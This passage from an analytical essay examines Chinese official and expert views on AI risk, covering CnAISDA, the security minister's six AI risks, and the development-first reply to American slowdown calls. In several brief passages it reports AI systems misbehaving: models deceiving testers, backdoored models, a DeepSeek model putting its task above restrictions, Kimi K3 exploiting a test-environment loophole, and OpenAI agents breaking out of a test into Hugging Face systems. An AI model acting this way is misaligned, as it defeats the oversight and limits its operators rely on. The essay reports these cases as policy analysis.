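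In the London statement, the scientists had an even better opportunity to warn of a threat to China itself. They compared a future AI disaster to the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, which they said had "decimated the global nuclear industry". Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union at the time, later called Chernobyl perhaps the real cause of the Soviet collapse. Few subjects interest the Chinese Communist Party more than the fall of its Soviet counterpart, yet the scientists used the accident only to warn that the public could lose trust in AI and miss out on its benefits.

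The scientists benefit considerably from describing the danger as one to all of humanity. Russell and Bengio could hardly sign a text meant to preserve Communist rule, so the joint statements depend on the broader wording. That wording also suits official language, and Zeng could quote the Party's slogan of a "community with a shared future for humanity" in the People's Daily and present his warning as support for Chinese diplomacy. A Chinese official can agree with him without admitting that the Party might fall.

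The appeal to humanity is weakened by the fact that nobody in Beijing is responsible for humanity. Ministries are responsible for growth, censorship, public order or military strength, and an official who hears of a danger to the whole world will tend to pass it to the diplomats. The government can then sincerely support global rules while its laboratories carry on, because the appeal asks all countries to show restraint together and they have not agreed to do so. The argument that uncontrolled AI threatens China itself does not depend on such an agreement.

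Singer and colleagues make a version of that argument, writing that dangerous behaviour might appear first in a Chinese laboratory and that Chinese leaders may worry more about homegrown AI than about foreign products most citizens can't access. The scientists don't make this point in their public statements, though it is arguably the one most relevant to a Chinese regulator.

### How the scientists built CnAISDA

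The scientists' most visible achievement is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes in November 2023, and several Chinese experts wanted an equivalent. Singer and colleagues describe a conference held by BAAI in June 2024, where Chinese panellists warmed to the idea after comments by Tegmark. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then put themselves forward for the role. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" that month and showed a slide at the United Nations in September that used a name close to the final one.

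The association debuted publicly in February 2025 at an event beside the Paris AI Action Summit. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, BAAI, CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a centre for industrial development under the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues name Yao, Xue, Zeng and Fu as the notable figures who helped build it. The document presented in Paris called for red lines, early warning thresholds for systems that "may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans", and the means to stop dangerous models from spreading and operating.

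Fu wrote that CnAISDA had government support, though no one has said publicly which department gave it. When Singer and colleagues published their study in June 2025, the association appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Its listed address and telephone number were Tsinghua's. Britain's institute started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA represents China abroad and advises the government. It does not test models itself, though some of its members do.

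"Safety" comes before "development" in the English name but after it in the Chinese one. Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders wanted to stress safety to foreigners while keeping development as the priority at home.

Singer and colleagues judged that the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions, and that the association represented "a minority position" in Chinese AI policy. They proposed the World AI Conference in July 2025 as an early test of its influence at home, and the results were mixed. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reported that Premier Li Qiang opened the conference. This shows that the event mattered to the central government, but not that CnAISDA did. The association ran its own plenary session on AI development and safety. According to the Chinese technology site IT Home, the speakers included Shanghai's executive vice-mayor and the head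 of a centre under the National Development and Reform Commission. Singer and colleagues had already guessed that this commission might be the association's patron.

At that session CAICT and other members released a framework of safety commitments for companies. It added frontier risks and international cooperation to the pledge that Chinese companies had signed in December 2024. So the scientists had an official audience and some influence on what industry promised, but the commitments were still voluntary.

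By then the Trump administration had already turned away from AI safety and, in June 2025, renamed the American institute. If Beijing had backed CnAISDA only to impress Washington, officials would have had little reason to keep appearing at its events, though they could still have been courting other governments.

### Whether the leaders heard them

IDAIS says participants presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads in Beijing in March 2024, and the statement on deception to officials and executives in Shanghai in July 2025. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, published by the research group FAR.AI, whose head signed the statement, reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". The organisers don't name the officials and have an interest in reporting success. Their account has the same weakness as Musk's, but it is somewhat stronger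 because many people were present.

Four months after the Beijing meeting, the Third Plenum called for an AI safety oversight system. Beyond the timing, little suggests that the meeting influenced this decision. Singer and colleagues note that the decision placed the clause beside pandemics and cybersecurity, and that the official explanation covered employment, privacy and the norms of international relations. If the red lines had inspired the clause, the explanation would probably have mentioned at least one of them. A later People's Daily article by a senior official in Jiangsu province came closer to the scientists' concerns by calling for research on the controllability of large general-purpose models, but it was one provincial official's interpretation of the clause.

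In 2023, however, Beijing launched its Global AI Governance Initiative, which Zeng now praises, before the Ditchley signatories published their statement. Some of the concern in official texts therefore predates IDAIS and may have come from Chinese advisers, foreign news or the officials' own thinking.

Zheng's lecture to the Politburo in April 2025 looks like the most direct channel. State media reported that Xi spoke at the session of unprecedented risks and called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The scientists in Venice had called for emergency preparedness seven months earlier. But China's Emergency Response Law of 2007 already required much the same for floods, epidemics and industrial accidents, so drafters could have found the wording without reading any statement on AI.

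The choice of lecturer doesn't show which side the leaders took either. Gao Wen, the computer scientist who gave the Politburo's only earlier lecture on AI, in 2018, holds the opposing view that falling behind is the greater danger. Lectures by scientists are also routine. Tan Tieniu, a computer vision specialist, spoke on AI to the legislature's standing committee the same year, and *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (2018) translates his lecture. For Politburo sessions, the state publishes the lecturer's name and a summary of Xi's remarks, but not the lecture. Zheng's reported warning about self-improving AI came three months after his April lecture, so it can't show what he told the leaders, and he isn't on the signature lists from the first four IDAIS meetings. He may have reached the same worries independently, or he may have spoken to the leaders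 mostly about chips and industry.

The causal link is much easier to show where the scientists wrote the text themselves. Xue's committee included human control in the 2021 ethical norms, two years before the first IDAIS meeting. The founders of CnAISDA wrote red lines into its first public document. In both cases the government let its advisers set down their concerns under a semi-official name but did not require any laboratory to act.

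Singer and colleagues are similarly cautious. They take Xi's speech as a sign that the CnAISDA group may be influencing the leadership, and their evidence is mainly that what Xi said resembles what the scientists asked for. They say it is still unclear whether the group can change domestic policy.

### Few, and speaking to foreigners?

Sceptics say that these scientists are a handful of well-travelled professors who tell foreigners what they want to hear. Some evidence supports the sceptics. Fu introduced CnAISDA in Paris and in an English-language newspaper article. Xue and Zeng work constantly with foreign institutions. Tsinghua dominates the group, and only Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed at all of the first four IDAIS meetings. No one from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Tencent, three of China's most important AI developers, signed at any of the four.

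Twenty-five people from Chinese institutions signed at least one of the first four statements, including founders or senior researchers of companies that build large models. In July 2024 nearly thirty organizations, including Huawei, SenseTime and the research institutes of Alibaba and Tencent, were listed as supporters of the West Bund Dialogue, a Shanghai network for AI safety and governance. That number probably overstates concern about uncontrolled AI, because *anquan* is so broad that a company can join such a network to talk about privacy or fraud.

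The claim that they speak mainly to foreigners is weaker. Yao was in Shanghai when he gave his warning about elimination, and Zeng made his most detailed case in the Party's newspaper. Other senior figures have told Chinese newspapers that people must stay in charge. Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, discussed the risks of AI agents with the China Economic Times, as translated in China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026). Li Meng, a former vice-minister of science, gave the National Business Daily an interview that became China Daily's *Humans must retain control of AI's development* (2026). Neither belongs to the IDAIS circle, but their concern, keeping control of household robots and software agents, is much milder than Zeng's.

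Academic interest has spread too. *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang et al., 2026), a Fudan University report on artificial superintelligence, lists contributors from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and a state standards institute. In September 2026 Xiao Qian, a deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, claimed in the American magazine *Foreign Policy* that China was forming a consensus on the importance of AI safety. She cited recent remarks on safety evaluations and responsible deployment by Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu. But she was arguing for talks between the Chinese and American governments, and developers who favour responsible deployment haven't necessarily agreed to slow down.

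It remains unclear how much influence the scientists have, and more speeches won't settle the question. The text of Zheng's lecture would help, as would accounts of the closed meetings from officials who attended them. The best evidence would be a rule that only the scientists' argument explains. If Beijing required companies to register large training runs before they began, or to prove that an unreleased model couldn't copy itself, the red lines would be the most likely source. China's censors have little use for a register of training runs, because a model that no one outside the laboratory can use spreads no forbidden content, so the 2023 rules exempt such models. A budget and testing staff for CnAISDA would be weaker evidence, because officials might pay for those to keep China's seat at international meetings.

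## The state security view: AI as a weapon against Party rule

Eight months after Zeng's People's Daily interview, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote openly that AI was threatening the Party's rule. Zeng had not mentioned any danger to the Party. He feared the AI systems themselves, while Chen blamed hostile people who use them.

Chen heads the Ministry of State Security (MSS), which runs China's civilian intelligence service and secret police. *China Cyberspace*, the CAC's magazine, posted his article on its WeChat account on 13 September 2026. In the opening, which the business magazine Caixin reprinted, he calls AI the main battlefield of global technological competition. He then summarises eight points from Xi's statements on AI. In David Cowhig's translation (*PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026), Xi's policy treats innovation as "the primary driving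 force" and security as "the baseline requirement".

The magazine's natural readers are the officials who police China's internet. But Donald Trump and Xi were due to meet on 24 September, and Taiwan's United Daily News expected AI to be one of their main topics (*陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅*, 2026). Chen may also have been addressing Washington, which would have given him a reason to stress American threats.

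### Chen's six risks

Chen's short passage on the risks, which the financial site JRJ reprinted in full, begins with political security. He writes that "hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives use deepfakes, AI-generated text and pictures, and automated troll accounts to mass-produce political rumours and stir up antagonism. He calls this opinion warfare and cognitive warfare, meaning an attempt to change how a population thinks. He says it is "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security", as translated in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026).

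Political security includes institutional security (制度安全), which concerns the socialist system, and ideological security (意识形态安全), which concerns the beliefs that justify that system. Official doctrine puts political security first, so Chen was ranking the danger at or near the top.

Chen next warns of cyberattacks. He cites two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in attack and defence. He says some countries and organisations can now find software flaws in bulk, link them automatically into a route of attack and carry out complex hacking tasks, which lowers the skill and money an attacker needs and endangers China's critical infrastructure. Martin points out that Chen does not accuse anyone of using either model against China, and does not discuss China's own hacking.

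The third risk is espionage. Foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect and analyse state data, trade secrets and personal information, and careless Chinese users type sensitive material into foreign AI products. Chen also warns that outsiders can remotely take over the device permissions of tools like "Lobster", the Chinese nickname for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that became a craze in China in the first half of 2026.

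The fourth is an unequal distribution of the technology. Chen says "relevant countries", plainly meaning the United States, use trade blacklists, export controls, industry standards and closed-source products to hold others back in the name of national security. This is a complaint about China's access to AI rather than a danger of AI, but by listing it Chen treats falling behind as a security threat in its own right.

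The fifth concerns how society is governed and, unlike the first four, doesn't require an enemy. Opaque algorithms and corrupted data may amplify existing prejudice, the misuse of personal information may destroy users' trust, and automated decisions make it hard to say who is responsible. Laws and ethical rules keep falling behind the technology.

The last is war. Chen writes that whoever can use algorithms to perceive, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield. He cites the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, in which he says AI moved from a supporting role to a key one.

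### No escaped AI on the list

None of the six risks is that an AI system could escape its operators' control, and the Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong*, does not occur in the passage. The summaries of Chen's remedies in United Daily News and in *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, from Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao, do not mention such a system either. The closest remedy they report is a broad call for research into the potential risks of new technologies.

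Three of Chen's examples come close to describing uncontrolled AI. When an outsider seizes an agent's permissions, its owner loses control of it, but a person is still in control. An automated hacking tool may work through a network without supervision, but in his account a country or organisation launched it. When nobody can explain an automated decision, the operators have lost some understanding of their system, but they can still switch it off.

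Musk's account left open the possibility that Chinese officials fear for the Party but can't say so in print. Chen has now linked AI with threats to Party rule in print, under his own name and in a regulator's magazine. A general ban on making that link therefore can't explain why nobody mentions runaway AI as such a threat.

A narrower taboo could still explain the omission. It is politically safe to say that foreigners might use AI against the Party, because that blames foreigners, but saying that a Chinese laboratory might build a system that overthrows the Party would cast doubt on a programme the Party promotes. Chen may have worried about this and left it out, or he may not have thought about it, and his article fits either explanation.

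Two officials could agree that AI threatens Party rule and still disagree about whether China should race to develop it. An official who fears enemies armed with AI has reason to want China to build better AI, while one who fears the AI itself has reason to want China to slow down.

### Why a security minister would put enemies first

There is a good argument for Chen's order of priorities. A system can escape control only if it has the ability, a harmful tendency and access to something it can damage. A hostile intelligence service already has the intent and can find its own way into a target. It needs AI for only part of the work, so a model too weak to escape its makers may be strong enough to help an attacker. Misuse will therefore probably become serious before loss of control does, and a ministry with limited staff would be right to address misuse first.

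Days before Chen's article, according to Martin, Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to search for software flaws. The group, which included two undergraduates at a university in Hunan, found several flaws in a major security product that were unknown to its makers. If students can do this, a foreign spy agency can too. Western governments have the same worry. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in June 2026 that advanced AI could reshape cyber operations within months. Most of the IDAIS statement, which scientists signed in London in April, also deals with misuse.

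The evidence on cyberattacks is incomplete, however. Martin writes that reports of software vulnerabilities have since reached record levels, but that nobody has yet seen a proportionate rise in attacks.

Chen's case on political rumours is weaker. He gives no example of AI-made propaganda that has damaged the Party. He does say that Chinese AI products had more than 500 million users by June 2026 and processed over 140 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) every day. But most of that use must involve products that already have to follow the censors' rules, so the figures are poor evidence of what foreign enemies have achieved.

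The ministry also has an interest in finding enemies, because its job is to catch spies and subversives. An article that attributes most AI risks to hostile foreigners helps justify giving the MSS a larger part in AI policy. That doesn't make Chen wrong, since foreign agencies do spy on China. But an organisation that recruits and trains people to look for hostile intent will be slow to notice dangers that arise without it.

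### His remedies

United Daily News lists Chen's remedies. The first is to uphold the Party's overall leadership, including the principles that the Party manages the internet and the Party manages data. He wants to turn "the advantage of Party leadership" into effective AI governance. He also asks ministries to work together and to build AI security into their work in other fields. He proposes a national platform to monitor AI security, issue early warnings and give regular guidance on risks. His other remedies are better technology, stronger laws, new forms of publicity and international cooperation.

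Lianhe Zaobao explains that by better technology he means more research into the basic principles of AI and into chips, development frameworks and software. He also wants China to build data reserves and computing networks faster. This remedy would speed up Chinese laboratories, and none of the others in either newspaper would slow them.

This is consistent if the danger comes from enemies. If China makes its own chips, other countries can't cut off its supply, and Chinese defenders with better models can find holes in their networks before foreigners do. But if the danger came from the AI itself, putting the Party in charge would not remove it. Party leadership works by giving orders to people who fear the consequences of disobeying, so it would ensure that laboratory directors obey Beijing but would not give them control of their models.

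### Political loyalty as a product requirement

Since 2023, the CAC had been dealing with the related problem of AI products that generate forbidden content without any enemy's involvement. Article 4 of the generative AI rules of July 2023 requires anyone who offers such a service to the public in China to uphold "core socialist values", twelve official virtues that include patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. It also bans content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image, or encourages separatism. A provider that discovers unlawful content must stop it, correct the model, for instance by further training, and report the matter to the authorities.

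TC260 turned these duties into tests. Its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), a forerunner of the 2025 standards, required developers to sample each source of training data and discard any source in which more than 5 per cent of the material was unlawful or harmful. Testers also had to ask the model at least 1,000 questions from a prepared bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers had to be acceptable.

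The tests also require the model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a second set that it ought to answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes. To pass, a chatbot therefore has to discuss politics and give answers the state can accept.

A July 2026 article in China Youth Daily, the newspaper of the Communist Youth League, describes this work. Jiang Cheng, who has labelled training data for ten years, was helping to train a language model for which little text was available. When his team asked foreign models about ethnic groups, some answers were politically ambiguous. The team now looks for official sources, checks samples of open data by hand, and runs all of it through a model that scores it for grammar, relevance, values, safety and factual accuracy.

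Those foreign models had presumably absorbed their views from their training text, without any tampering by spies, and a Chinese model trained on the same text would do the same. The 90 per cent pass mark also tacitly allows for the possibility that even a careful developer can't fully determine what a model will say. In a narrow sense, the censors already work on the problem that worries Zeng, which is how to get a machine to behave as its makers intend. But they judge its behaviour by what it says about politics, and have had little reason to ask what else it might do.

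Two Chinese academics come closer to describing a threat that involves no enemy. Zhang Yanhua and Xu Fan, of the China University of Mining and Technology, argue that AI used in public administration can distance some people from mainstream ideology and weaken their identification with the political system. One cause they give is a failure of gatekeeping, and they recommend stronger human checks on what recommendation algorithms show people. In their account, ordinary, well-meant technology could slowly erode support for the Party. This is still very different from an AI system acting against its operators, and one abstract by two university researchers is weak evidence of what ministers think.

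The security services usually blame ideological trouble on an enemy. On 21 April 2026 the MSS posted a warning, summarised by United Daily News, about "AI poisoning", which means slipping malicious material into the data used to train models. The ministry said hostile foreign forces might use it to spread political rumours through chatbots, smear the Party and government, and carry out ideological infiltration. It told AI operators to check where their data comes from and keep it traceable.

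*China Cyberspace* used the same language in November 2026, two months after Chen's article, in a commentary on managing online content. The commentary welcomed AI as technical support for the censors' work but also called it a new test. It listed covert mobilisation and precisely targeted infiltration among the dangers online.

### Is the concern only about enemies?

One interpretation is that the security apparatus worries about what adversaries could do with AI, rather than about harm to people in general. Chen's list supports this, since five of its six risks involve a hostile state, a rival or a battlefield opponent, and he evaluates each by what it does to China. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government had already opposed using AI to manipulate opinion and interfere in other countries' social systems. Chen restates this from the point of view of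 the country under attack.

The adversarial interpretation fits Chen's article better, despite some evidence against it. Chen says AI should serve the well-being of all humanity and, according to Martin, calls it an "international public good" that should help poorer countries close the "intelligence gap". He also worries about bias and privacy violations, which chiefly hurt ordinary Chinese people. But the passages on humanity concern sharing the benefits of AI, and they help China present itself as an open alternative to the United States. When Chen discusses dangers, he largely stops mentioning humanity. Still, it would be a mistake to extend the adversarial interpretation to the whole government.

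The day after its magazine published Chen's article, the CAC issued a new version of its AI governance framework that, Martin reports, named loss of control as a core risk. The framework is guidance, not law, but its list of risks differs from the minister's, which shows that two of the bodies responsible for AI security describe the danger differently.

Chen came across as milder in the English-language press. The headline of China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) is about regulation, and the line below it is about technology outpacing the law, the fifth and least political of the risks he lists.

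An adversarial outlook doesn't rule out cooperation either. Rivals can agree to prevent accidents that would hurt them both, as Washington and Moscow did with nuclear weapons. But they first have to believe such an accident is possible, and Chen does not discuss that possibility.

### How this view could come to include rogue AI

The ministry already has some of the concepts it would need. Its April post on poisoning also described hidden back doors, in which an attacker alters a model so that it behaves normally until a particular keyword appears, then produces false information the attacker has prepared. Ordinary checks rarely catch this. Zeng's deceptive models, which behave well when they detect a test, would look much the same to an inspector, although their fault comes from training rather than from an enemy. Once the ministry's engineers have tools for finding back doors, they may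 well come across this kind of deception too.

Security officials would find it easier to accept that a foreign AI had gone rogue than that a Chinese one had. If an American AI agent escaped its operators and began attacking Chinese networks, they could describe it as a danger from America, as they already describe Mythos. But they might not recognise the escape, because hostile code from an American company's servers looks like an American attack, and officials who expect enemies would probably treat it as one. That could turn an accident into a confrontation between the two states, even if the American government truthfully denied responsibility.

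The armed forces offer another possible way to raise the problem of uncontrolled AI with the Party. A founding principle of the Chinese state is that the Party, rather than the government or the generals, commands the army. Chen treats military AI as a contest over who strikes more accurately and does not discuss its effect on command. But when an officer acts on a machine's recommendation without being able to check it, part of the decision leaves the chain of command that ends with Xi. For a Party that fears disloyal generals, this may be the most natural way into the argument, because it concerns obedience, which the Party has always cared about, and requires no belief in superintelligence.

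The State Council Information Office's 2025 white paper on national security puts the protection of the Party's ruling position under one heading and the safety of emerging fields, such as AI, under another. An official who treats runaway AI as a technical safety problem has no particular reason to connect it with the Party's survival, although the order to stop non-political risks from becoming political ones gives him some reason to.

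A change of view would appear in print, most clearly as a statement by the MSS or in *Qiushi* that an AI system acting on its own, with no hostile person behind it, threatens political security. The word *shikong* alone would not be enough, because the CAC uses it in technical guidance that doesn't mention Party rule. The statement would also have to cover Chinese systems, since a warning that American companies are losing control of theirs might be only propaganda. An order to the ministries and the army to test their own AI agents for disobedience would be stronger evidence, because an official who thought only foreigners were dangerous would have no reason to give it.

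## The development-first view: falling behind is the greater danger

Chen Yixin listed unequal access to AI as one of six dangers. Other people in Chinese government and industry consider it the main one. They think technological weakness threatens China more than uncontrolled AI does, and that American talk of catastrophe helps keep China weak.

Supporters of this view sum it up as 不发展是最大的不安全, "not developing is the greatest insecurity". The term for insecurity, *bu anquan*, is broad enough to cover a lost war, a chip embargo and a stagnant economy. The saying is a slogan, and its authority depends on who repeats it. Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018, came close to it in December 2026 when he said that "development is paramount". Official doctrine is more balanced. The Party's standard wording is that security is the precondition for development and development is the guarantee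 of security, and the slogan keeps only the second half.

### Why weakness looks so dangerous

Xi said at a national science awards ceremony in June 2024 that China's capacity for innovation was still relatively weak and that other countries controlled some key core technologies, according to The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024). Two months later, Sheehan's *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) described China's leaders as "acutely concerned with falling further behind the United States", while also documenting their growing interest in AI safety.

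Chinese schools teach that the country missed the industrial revolution and that foreign powers then preyed on it. In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference that countries must "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI". Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thought he meant the digital divide between rich and poor countries, according to CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI*. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, thought Xi was also saying that China itself does not intend to be a follower this time.

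Engineers worry more specifically about computing power. At a meeting of Chinese AI developers in Beijing in January 2026, Yao Shunyu of Tencent named chip production as a main bottleneck, especially lithography, the process that prints circuits on silicon. Lin Junyang, technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that the United States had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates both remarks. In September Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said his company could not make enough AI computing equipment to meet demand at home.

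Not everyone who puts development first thinks coming second would be a disaster. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argued in February 2026 that Americans see a winner-take-all race, while Beijing expects to catch up quickly even if the United States gets there first, as China did with smartphones and electric cars. The Russian technology site iXBT.com, which summarises his argument, also quotes Yang Qiang, a Hong Kong computer scientist, making the same point about the internet and WeChat.

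If Chan is right, the slogan is overstated. A country that can reliably catch up doesn't need to match every American advance immediately, and it can learn from American accidents before it builds the same systems. But catching up requires chips, which the export controls are meant to keep from China. The fear of falling behind is therefore a fear that this time other countries will prevent China from catching up.

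### The economic case: AI Plus

The government's main programme for putting AI to work is AI Plus (人工智能+), which aims to bring the technology into every part of the economy. Premier Li Qiang introduced the term in his annual report to the legislature in 2024, and a year later he called for AI in more industries and settings (Xu 2025, *HKUST leverages AI for national innovation*). In August 2025 the State Council set targets for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The areas covered include science, industry, consumption, public services and government.

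The case for the programme rests on growth. Weak household spending and a property debt crisis have held back the Chinese economy since the pandemic, and the leadership hopes that technology will replace construction as the main source of growth. Growth also pays for the army and helps the Party justify its rule. On this view, an official who held AI back to protect political security would weaken that security.

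But most of what AI Plus promises doesn't require the most powerful AI. A factory can use a cheap, reliable model to spot faulty parts on camera, and a hospital can use one to help with its records. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes China as concentrating on cheap, near-frontier models that anyone can download, largely because export controls limit what else it can do. The September 2026 calls to slow down were about frontier systems, so a slowdown would leave Chinese factories free to adopt the models they already have. This is close to Tegmark's argument that tools can deliver the growth without AGI.

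Developers can fairly reply that agents running a whole process without supervision still make too many mistakes, and that better models would make fewer. A pause would therefore have some downside, though a much smaller one than the slogan implies.

AI Plus would also make misbehaviour by AI much more damaging to the Chinese state, which the programme is meant to strengthen. A runaway system can do harm only where people have given it access, and AI Plus deliberately gives agents that access across most of the economy and the administration. The programme does not make any model more likely to misbehave.

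### The reply to the American calls

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay proposing that AI companies slow the development of frontier models so that safety work could catch up. Elon Musk and OpenAI head Sam Altman endorsed the proposal. Amodei said that pacing AI would eventually need China's cooperation. He also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines out of Chinese hands and to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

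Global Times, a nationalist newspaper under the People's Daily, replied the next day. It called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was to curb China's AI, protect an American monopoly and shut China out of global governance. A Chinese-language version, summarised by United Daily News, objected that Amodei would first choke off China's supplies to widen the American lead and only then negotiate a joint slowdown. The measures the paper saw as containment were the ban on chips and equipment, a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the answers of a stronger one), and tighter protection against the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

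China Daily followed on 14 September with an editorial calling the three Americans' statements a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. Its editors compared the proposal to a club "whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The commerce ministry said the essay was further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Amodei, however, runs a private company and was criticising his own industry.

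The foreign ministry's response was the mildest. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the same day that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, but he did not say that AI was safe. Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* reports that he was asked about both the calls to slow down and Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatens American national security, so "fearmongering" may refer to talk of a China threat as much as to talk of uncontrolled AI.

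Global Times argued in its editorial that shutting China out would make AI development costlier for the whole world and add to the "risks of loss of control". This argument for including China works only if the danger is real, so it fits badly with the idea that the danger is an American invention. On 10 September, three days before the editorial, a Chinese news site carried a Global Times report on three Anthropic researchers who feared that uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The opening, in Cowhig's translation, relays their warning without mocking it. Li Qiang had warned in June of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology". Chinese officials and editors seem quite willing to talk about loss of control as long as the warning doesn't come with a demand on China.

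### A reasonable suspicion and what it leaves open

Beijing has good reason to suspect American motives. Washington began restricting China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, so China was already developing AI more slowly than it wanted long before the head of any leading American laboratory proposed slowing down. According to *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, a China Daily opinion article (Wang and Zhang, 2026), the American government demanded in June 2026 that Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it took the models offline worldwide. A month earlier, Anthropic had published a paper with two scenarios for 2028, one of which gives the United States a commanding lead. The suspicion isn't confined to Beijing. ChinAI, an American newsletter that translates Chinese writing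 on AI, compared the company's beliefs about China to religious dogma in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*.

Haber.ba's Bosnian report *Nova velika bitka SAD-a i Kine* quotes Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, as saying that China was definitely not ready to slow down on terms set by American companies. This seems right, because Amodei's plan would have China accept a slower pace while the chip controls stayed in force, and few governments would take that offer from a rival.

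But even if Amodei wants to contain China, AI could still escape control. Finding out whether it can requires examining the systems, which Chinese researchers have begun to do. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* reports that Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety company, tested version 4.1 of DeepSeek's model. The company found substantial improvements, but also cases in which the model prioritized finishing its task over the restrictions on it. Its chief scientist, Dong Yinpeng, explained that models trained by trial and error discover strategies their developers did not foresee. These findings came from a Chinese company, so American interests do not explain them.

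Some of the Chinese criticism is also hard to test. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in Global Times after American officials rejected a moratorium for fear of losing to China, quotes experts who say that Americans on both sides of the debate want to contain China. If calling for a slowdown and refusing one are both proof of containment, no American position on a slowdown could count against the theory. One of the experts, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, did make a testable claim, that "no company will actually slow down." Amodei and Altman have since written that their companies slowed internal development, and Altman said that this did real harm to his company's competitive position. Both men are describing their own companies, so this is only weak evidence against Ma's claim.

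Qi also cites a Stanford University report that puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. That figure is hard to reconcile with another argument for putting development first. Xu of Huawei suggested that same week that American companies might perceive risks that Chinese developers cannot, because American models are more advanced. According to The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*, he said Chinese companies might have to "speed up their pace" before they could feel those risks too. If the gap is as small as Global Times reports, Chinese companies should already be able to feel them.

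Xu has a point that researchers can't study a dangerous behaviour in a model too weak to show it. But he also said that development and risk needed to be balanced, and Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of the computing equipment that faster development would require. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in the closed environment where testers were examining its hacking skills, so Chinese developers apparently don't have to speed up to encounter dangerous behaviour.

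### Gao Wen's limits and Xue Lan's objection

Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, offers a more careful version of the development-first view. The South China Morning Post reported his remarks at a governance forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in early December 2026. In the version carried by the Russian news site 72news, he said that China should not restrict AI development merely because of one fear or another, and that regulators should concentrate on making systems trustworthy. He would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

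Gao concedes a good deal to Zeng Yi and the signatories of the Beijing red lines, since he would restrict systems that rewrite their own goals, which is close to what they fear. But he would let developers continue until a system shows one of these properties, whereas the Beijing signatories wanted developers to demonstrate beforehand that their systems would not cross the lines.

Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, supported Gao at the same forum. He said evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He argued that AI is an engineering system that people built, and that civil aviation shows strict safety rules can coexist with innovation. He also supported requiring companies to report incidents.

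The aviation comparison supports the other side at least as much. Tegmark uses it too, because regulators don't let an aircraft carry passengers until its maker has shown that it is safe. An AI model can also do harm before release, whereas an aircraft prototype on the ground endangers few people. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A licence required only at release would have come too late to prevent this. The fact that people built the system is little reassurance, since people also built the Chernobyl reactor. Weng Chunlu's *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025) uses that accident as a metaphor for AI and calls for safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems. Weng is only a doctoral student, but he studies at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, and he argues in the Party's language of "bottom-line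 thinking".

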